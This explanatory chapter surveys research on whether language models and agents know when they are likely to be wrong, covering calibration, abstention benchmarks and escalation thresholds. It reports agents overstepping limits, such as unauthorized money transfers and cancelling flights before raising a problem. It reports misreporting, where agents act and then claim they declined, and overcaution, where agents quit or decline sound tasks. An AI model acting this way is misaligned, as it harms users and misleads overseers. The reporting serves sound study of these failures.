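Self-assessment can help only if confidence tends to be lower when the answer is wrong, which was not true of Citigroup's trader. This is easiest to check in a language model with single questions, which the model either answers or declines. A wrong answer has no effect on the world, and researchers can mark thousands of answers against a key. Success on tasks with many steps is harder to predict, and the evidence on those tasks is covered later.

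### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 when someone asks for Australia's capital, we can read that as 90% confidence. Collecting token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but most commercial services don't reveal them, as Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. Token probabilities also mix confidence in a fact with confidence in its wording, because the model splits probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" even though both give the same answer.

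A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the answer, but models tend to give high percentages.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, and software has to recognize that "12 March" and "March 12th" are the same answer. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the matching wrong answers make the model appear certain.

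The last method is a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and predicts whether the answer will be right. A probe takes little compute to run, but training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It may not work on kinds of question it wasn't trained on.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three of these methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained it to reason through questions that require facts from several paragraphs, deleting some paragraphs so that it often lacked the information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets. They also tried a classifier, a second copy of the model trained to judge the first one's answers, which roughly doubles the computing required.

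| Source of confidence | AUROC, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The stated percentages were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities were far too high, probably because the model had already settled on an answer while reasoning, but on familiar questions they were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities therefore resemble the overconfident Agent B in the refund example, while the probe is closer to Agent A, with reasonable calibration and almost no discrimination. Every method that showed some discrimination on familiar questions showed less on unfamiliar ones.

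### From the 2022 claim to the models of 2026

The idea that models largely know what they know comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). The researchers asked a model whether an answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. According to the summary in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities when prompted the right way.

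Later work suggests that the claim holds only under some conditions. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Commercial models go through this stage, and their users usually see only the models' stated confidence percentages.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models for a percentage on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The test uses the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is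 better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103 (lower is better), and five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. It would have scored 0.143 if it had given 82.7% confidence on every question, so its confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some of those distinctions were easy to make, though. A model that merely recognizes the kiosk question as unanswerable and gives 25% confidence gets much of the credit, and hard cases in real work are seldom so easy to recognize.

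*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a more recent audit, found large differences between leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave its answers about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain questions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. On the buried questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 scored answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 22 of those were wrong. A rule that stopped the model when its confidence was below 90% would have caught only four of its 26 errors. A higher threshold would catch more if the model's answers at 99% confidence are more reliable than those at 95%.

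There are some signs that models are becoming more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source, and found that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models give verdicts that agree better with their stated confidence. But the verdict and the stated confidence can both be wrong even when they agree.

### Why guessing pays

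Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace models' factual errors to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, where many facts follow no pattern that would let it work out the ones it missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they argue, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

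Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40, and an average of 70, with 30 errors, if it guesses. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would therefore rank it higher for guessing.

A penalty for errors changes this. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and k the points deducted for a wrong one. Answering earns p − (1 − p)k on average, and abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only when

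p / (1 − p) > k.

To make the model answer only above a confidence t, the examiner sets the penalty k to t/(1 − t), so the condition for answering becomes p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% threshold, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which looks like an error.) With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses scores −20 from 70 right answers and 30 errors, while the model that abstains when unsure still scores 60.

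This is the escalation threshold in another form. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t) points, which equals 1/(1 − t). Dividing the first loss by the second gives 1 − t, and subtracting that from 1 gives t.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions of the main benchmarks, because a few specialist hallucination tests won't outweigh the rest. The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain, though it still has to recognize which answers to withhold.

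*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. GPT-5 on its high setting was right 39% of the time, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, which puts its score at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was right less often, at 36%, but had the highest score of the models tested, at only 4.8.

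Scores have risen a great deal in a year. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and scores 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than declining to answer, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The comparison is rough because the questions have changed, but it suggests that these models make fewer errors mainly because they know more, and hardly at all because they are more willing to admit ignorance.

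When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon don't answer a question correctly, they give a wrong answer only 4% of the time, the lowest rate in the table. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered correctly, so it can't show which model best judges what it knows.

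### Questions with no good answer

A question can also be impossible to answer as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. AbstentionBench collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Some of the mathematics and science questions are ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted. The researchers measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have. A small language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

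Larger models were little better at abstaining than small ones. Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion. Training models to reason made them worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and the drop appeared even in mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. Letting one of the two reason for longer produced more correct answers, but it abstained as often as before or less often. This model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning, then invented the missing details and gave a definite answer.

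In a series of models saved after successive stages of training, abstention got worse after the stage that rewards only answers a program can check, as Kalai's argument predicts. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

Newer studies support the findings from the two early-2025 reasoning models, which would be thin evidence by themselves. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of reasoning models and their ordinary versions and found the same weakness overall. As a remedy, it proposes rewarding shorter reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in 2.6% when the instruction could have meant several objects. Within the GPT 5.4 family,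 more reasoning meant less abstention.

ConfidenceBench seems to show the opposite, because GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 on low reasoning effort to 0.117 on the standard setting (and was 0.121 on high). But the test asks for a confidence percentage on every question, and reasoning also raises the number of right answers. A model given a defective question has to notice the defect unprompted and then say so. In *PhantomBench* (2026), open models went along with an invented concept 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and then fail to abstain. An operator will therefore learn more by separately asking the model whether a request makes sense than by waiting for it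 to object.

### Rewarding honest percentages

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead of the prompt. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best average score by reporting its true probability of being right.

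Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model gives a probability of 70%, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it gives 100%, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. If it gives 50%, the penalty is 0.25 either way. When the true probability is p and the model gives q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

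If the reward were based on the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. The first term removes this incentive by rewarding correct answers. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score and similar bounded rules. It fails for the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit.

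On familiar questions, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and barely affected accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34.

Part of the gain carried over to the six unfamiliar sets. Calibration error there was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary reward and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. An error of 0.21 is still too large for anyone to trust a fixed confidence threshold. But the model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on unfamiliar questions (AUROC 0.68) as on familiar ones (0.69), so an operator in a new field could grade a sample of answers and reset the threshold. A version trained on mathematics transferred less well, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60 and calibration error rising from 0.10 to 0.25.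 These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Stopping partway through

A model that reasons at length may go wrong halfway and then generate thousands of tokens before reaching a bad answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) uses a probe to stop the model early. After each token, the probe estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the model stops and hands the question over. The threshold is the value of handing it over, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

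With perfect estimates, this rule provably does at least as well on average as always finishing or deciding from the question alone. It can do worse than checking only once, at a later point, because a line of reasoning that looks hopeless sometimes recovers.

They tested two small models on school mathematics and Olympiad problems, and compared the accuracy of the answers each method let through. The table shows the Olympiad results when the models abstained on 90% of questions.

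| | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no abstention | 16% | 43% |
| Best alternative method | 34% | 75% |
| Stopping partway | 64% | 91% |

One alternative, asking the model beforehand whether it could answer correctly, often did no better than never abstaining. Abstaining under this rule makes Qwen more accurate on the problems it finishes, but it also loses most of its correct solutions. Out of 100 problems, Qwen would have solved 43 without the rule. With it, Qwen finishes ten and gets about nine right, so it loses about 34 correct solutions and avoids nearly all the errors. When it abstains less often, it loses fewer correct solutions but makes more errors.

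A probe trained on school problems did almost as well on Olympiad problems as one trained on Olympiad problems, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly weaker. Both datasets contain mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so a company that wanted a probe for refund decisions would still need its own marked cases.

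## Whether agents can predict their own success

Fixing a bug in a large program may take an agent dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict whether such work will succeed. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks that require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100.

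### Estimates before and after the work

A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the program's files but not run any code. In the "before" condition it saw only the task and the existing program, and in the "after" condition it also saw the finished fix. In a third condition, it was prompted to look for bugs in the fix before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
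|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After doing the work, all three models estimated their success rates to be at least twice the actual rates. Across all conditions, the models gave a confidence of 70% or more to 62% of their failures, but a confidence below 30% to only 11% of their successes.

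The AUROC figures are close to chance and very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude after it. All three models predicted success slightly less well once they had seen the fix, though any one of these differences could be luck. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success for a change to a web browser because it might not know the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking fix, but the fix failed.

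Looking for bugs lowered every model's confidence. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that both models were finding real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on failures and successes, so the prompt only made it more pessimistic. The bug search cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

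### Recalibration and what it leaves out

Recalibration corrects general optimism more cheaply. Kaddour and colleagues took GPT's estimates after the work and rescaled them with a curve that converts stated confidence into actual success rates. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. (With 100 tasks, a success rate has a sampling error of about five points, so the ECE would probably be higher on new tasks.)

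Rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.58. For example, an operator might accept the half of the fixes with the highest confidence and send the rest to a programmer. The table shows how many of the accepted fixes would work if 35% of all fixes work and the confidence scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Accepted fixes that work |
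|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.71 | 49% |
| 0.85 | 59% |
| 1 | 70% |

The operator has given up half of the agent's work to raise its success rate by five points. Under the same assumption, about 95% of the recalibrated estimates would be between 23% and 48%. If a bad fix costs four times as much as a referral, the agent should act only when its estimate is above 75%. Practically no fix would qualify, so the recalibrated agent would refer everything, which is safer than trusting its original estimates but no more useful than having no agent.

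Other studies have also found good calibration that a model could match by always stating its average pass rate. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), recalibration on a set of short programming problems greatly reduced the Brier score, but only to about the score that always stating the average pass rate would get. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on 398 proofs in theoretical computer science. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of only about two points, but the checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so a model that gave every proof a 2% chance would have been just as well calibrated.

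### Confidence during the work

A warning partway through a task could stop an agent before it does any damage. At the 25%, 50% and 75% points of each task, Kaddour and colleagues showed the second copy of each model the record so far and asked it to estimate the chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate. The drop was almost no help in telling successes from failures, because Claude lost confidence on both, and slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was an exception, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

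Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend. They asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to estimate their chance of success after every action on 499 programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The difference may come from who made the estimate, since Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy to look for signs of confusion.

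The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their AUROC dropped below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly as they worked. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others in calibration or discrimination.

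Agents are best at telling their successes from their failures on research tasks, in which they search the web for an obscure fact or answer an expert-level question. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three sets of such tasks. The models' final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Flagging every answer with less than 90% confidence would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers would have been wrong.

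Halfway through, however, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues think this is because agents often abandon one line of search for another, which happened 8.5 times per run on one benchmark. An agent's confidence halfway through may be about a line of search it is about to drop. In command-line tasks, where early actions change files and limit what the agent can do later, agents switched less often and the halfway AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78.

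The contrast with Kaddour and colleagues' results may be partly because the models could check different things. An agent that finds the right web page can often see that it matches the question, and one working at a command line can run its program. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could only read the code, so the study may understate how well an agent with access to tests can judge its work.

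An agent's confidence at the end of a task is useful for deciding whether to release a report or a piece of code, but it comes too late to prevent a refund the agent has already issued.

Confidence scores collected during a task can also seem to predict success for reasons unrelated to confidence. Matsnev combined GPT-5.1's confidence at every step of simulated household tasks into a single score, their geometric mean, and got an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the model's confidence with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using only the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed attempts were longer, and the combined score tends to fall as steps are added. An external program could count the steps without asking the agent anything.

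### Learning from results

An agent might judge itself better after seeing some of its own failures. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract or none would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

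By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious without getting better at predicting which contracts it would succeed at. GPT-4.1 also saw its own failures but hardly changed its behavior, and its average profit stayed near zero. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

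Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained an agent to predict its own success. The agent attempts each task six times, and at every step it gives an action and its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. After each attempt, the training software rewards the confidence stated at each step, using the Brier score to compare it with the final outcome. It uses the final outcome because several actions may be reasonable at any one step. It also rewards success on the task.

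Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on simulated household tasks with a reward for accurate confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. A control version trained without that reward had an ECE of 0.43.

Most of that improvement came from learning how rare success was. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always gave 5.7% would have had an ECE near zero. Discrimination improved less. In the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

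The overall AUROC combines two abilities, recognizing tasks the agent is bad at and noticing that a particular attempt is going wrong. Hathidara isolated the second by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC for these comparisons was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no significant improvement. The agent had mainly learned to recognize, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. In a second set of text-based games, training did improve its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, but only in the early steps.

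An agent that can predict its own success could help decide which tasks to accept, but it would still miss an occasional failure on a task it usually does well. An operator might get much of the same benefit from a record of the agent's success rate on each kind of task.

### Information, tools and model size

Such intermittent failures are common. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times with each of many combinations of instructions, model and time limit. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. On three of the four tasks, more than half of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination, even among serious attempts.

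The agents had to find and operate published scientific models, such as one that estimates galaxies' redshifts from images. In half of the combinations, they also had to predict their own scores, and on average they predicted higher scores than they got. Full instructions reduced this error more than anything else the researchers varied in the main experiment, and also improved the scores. The smallest of three Qwen models was the most overconfident, but the largest was no better than the middle one.

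Telling the agents to check their work had little effect. The share that compared their answers with reference data rose only from 19% to 22%, and about three-quarters checked only the format. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their answers, the share that made such comparisons roughly tripled and the prediction error fell sharply. That tool had access to the correct answers, so a realistic one would help less.

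On the astronomy quiz, the agents made a different kind of misjudgment and lost points by relying too little on their own knowledge. The language model could answer 97% of the questions by itself, while the specialist model supplied with the task answered 67%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%.

A single confidence figure can also obscure why an agent is unsure, which matters because a vague request and a difficult task call for different responses. Matsnev asked five models to rate both their confidence in the next action and how unclear the request was. The agent had to ask for clarification if the rating for unclearness reached 0.5. He removed details from half the requests and measured performance with the F1 score, which rises when an agent catches vague requests and falls when it asks unnecessary questions. On household tasks, the average F1 score rose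 from 0.39 with a single confidence figure to 0.68 with both ratings.

The improvement depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the vague household requests but only 11% of the vague shopping requests. It was overconfident in its actions on every benchmark, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Success rates fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the prompts asked for more self-assessment. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra work distracting the models, but a difference this small could be chance.

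*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found a clearer effect of model size when models estimated their chance of success before command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the weaker small model both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model in none.

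Even so, GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by predicting its average success rate every time. More capable models aren't reliably better at self-assessment either. When Barkan and colleagues compared models within the Llama, GPT and Claude families, only the Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence and better discrimination as they became more capable.

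### Newer models

Many of these results come from models that are now well behind the best. Kaddour and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025, and the newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Studies of models from 2026 still find large errors, but not always in the same direction.

*AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their predictions had little relation to their results. The later GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, predicting scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, often by more than ten points, and predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

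Some newer models can rank tasks usefully despite being far too optimistic. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed the unclear and already solved ones, leaving 87. The model's estimates implied it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine. Its AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

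The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given itself at least a 75% chance of settling, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with those 17, but should expect most attempts to fail.

Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. If a model's estimates err in both directions, the tasks with high estimates will include many where it overestimated its chances. The same thing happens when an agent accepts only tasks it is confident about, so its operator should measure its success rate on those tasks. A random sample would make its confidence look more accurate than it is.

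## Benchmarks on when agents should stop, ask or hand over

Other recent benchmarks test whether agents stop when they should, ask for missing information or pass the task to a person, rather than how well they estimate their chances of success. A badly designed test of this kind is easy to cheat. For example, if the right response to every task is to decline, an agent that always declines gets full marks.

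### Paired tasks

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using two versions of each task that differ in one detail. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 draft of a policy and then write a briefing from it. In the first version, the records agree. In the second, the file's data give the year as 2024 but the registry gives 2025, so the agent should point out the conflict and stop.

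The agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first version and declines in the second, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, so a higher score requires noticing the detail.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as sending email, deleting files and transferring money. Software wrote the tasks. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. When a task involves changing something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a language model judges whether the agent declined in its final message. The agent has to get both the tool call and the final message right. The table gives results for three of the 17 models,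 as of July 2026.

| | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

In every row, the third figure is almost exactly the product of the first two, as we would expect if a model's ability to do a task were unrelated to its ability to detect a reason not to. Liu and colleagues measured this relationship directly within each model and found a correlation of about −0.1. Newer models weren't consistently better at declining. The Claude and Gemini families improved by 13 and 22 points over recent versions, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at declining.

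Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tie for the best score, but they aren't equivalent for an operator. If five in every 100 requests had something wrong with them, then at the rates in the table Gemini would mishandle about nine sound requests and two defective ones, and Claude about 22 sound requests and one defective one. Claude's extra caution is worthwhile only if mishandling a defective request does at least roughly 20 times as much harm as mishandling a sound one.

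The agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67% of pairs right on average) and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). They were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They refused 63% of the tasks they should have declined when the task involved an action such as sending or deleting something, and 62% when they only had to write a report. The optimal escalation threshold rises with the harm an error would do, but these agents showed no sign of applying such a threshold.

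### Refusing after the fact

Agents properly declined in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In 19.7% they went ahead. In 17.8% they took no critical action but didn't tell the user, which does no direct harm but may leave the user thinking the job is done. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), they acted and then told the user they had declined.

One task asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would leave the traveler without a flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent $500 transfers without authorization after noting that the tool for verifying them was missing. In about one in ten runs where these two models should have declined to make a change, they made the change first and declined afterwards. An operator who counted refusals by reading agents' messages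 would record all of these runs as successes.

Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million. The simulated account didn't hold enough money, and nothing else stopped them.

Some of the tasks look fine at first, and the problem emerges only as the agent works. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received evidence of the problem from one of its tools before it went ahead, so more investigation wouldn't have prevented most of them.

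### Impossible tasks

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to make ordinary tasks impossible by removing the tools that three strong models had all used to solve them. Two annotators checked 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible. The prompt told each model to check that it had the tools it needed and, if it didn't, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing.

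Even with this instruction, the nine models tested in May 2026 often carried on. GPT-5.5 carried on least often, on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B most often, on 73.9%. AgentAbstain found a similar rate for GPT-5.5, which failed to decline about 22% of tasks with a missing tool, counting only those it could do with the tool present. Carrying on used two to five times as many tokens as stopping.

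Reasoning before acting lowered the rate of carrying on by about 15 points in two mid-sized Qwen models, but raised it by about five points in the largest. In the tests discussed earlier, reasoning made models worse at abstaining, mostly when they had to notice a defect on their own. Here the prompt specified what to look for.

Splitting the work between two models seemed to help much more. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone. When it only planned, listing the tools a task needed before another model did the work, the figure fell to as little as 2.6%. But Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that stopped every task would have scored a perfect 0%. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from judgment and how much from a general reluctance to proceed. Running the same pairs on the original,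 solvable tasks would answer this.

### What caution costs

The simplest way to make an agent more cautious is to include an instruction to be cautious in its prompt. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (October 2025), using ToolEmu, a set of 144 risky tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. One task is to withdraw a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, an agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money.

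Bonagiri and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on 12 models. The milder one allowed the agent to quit at any time. It raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the Bitcoin agent still sent the money after noticing the ambiguity. The stronger one required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It raised safety by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. With this addition, the Bitcoin agent asked which address to use.

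The averages hide large differences between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23. Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1%, and its score fell slightly.

The tiny loss of helpfulness is hard to interpret, because every ToolEmu task leaves something out on purpose, and an agent that quits for a good reason gets 2 out of 3 points for helpfulness. Without the instruction, the models averaged about 1.0, so an agent that quit every task immediately could have looked both safer and more helpful than most of them. The agents also seem to have quit too often. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 1.05 for helpfulness, so the tasks it quit can't have averaged more than about 1.45, which means the evaluator considered many of those decisions unjustified.

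In *Designing for Doubt* (June 2026), Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian counted the lost work directly. They used 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent should pause, and 24 safe ones, in which the user has already given explicit approval. All involve either staff records and bonuses or running servers and databases. The researchers compared a prompt that told the agent to work efficiently, a prompt that added a mild safety policy, and a gate that inspected each tool call before it ran.

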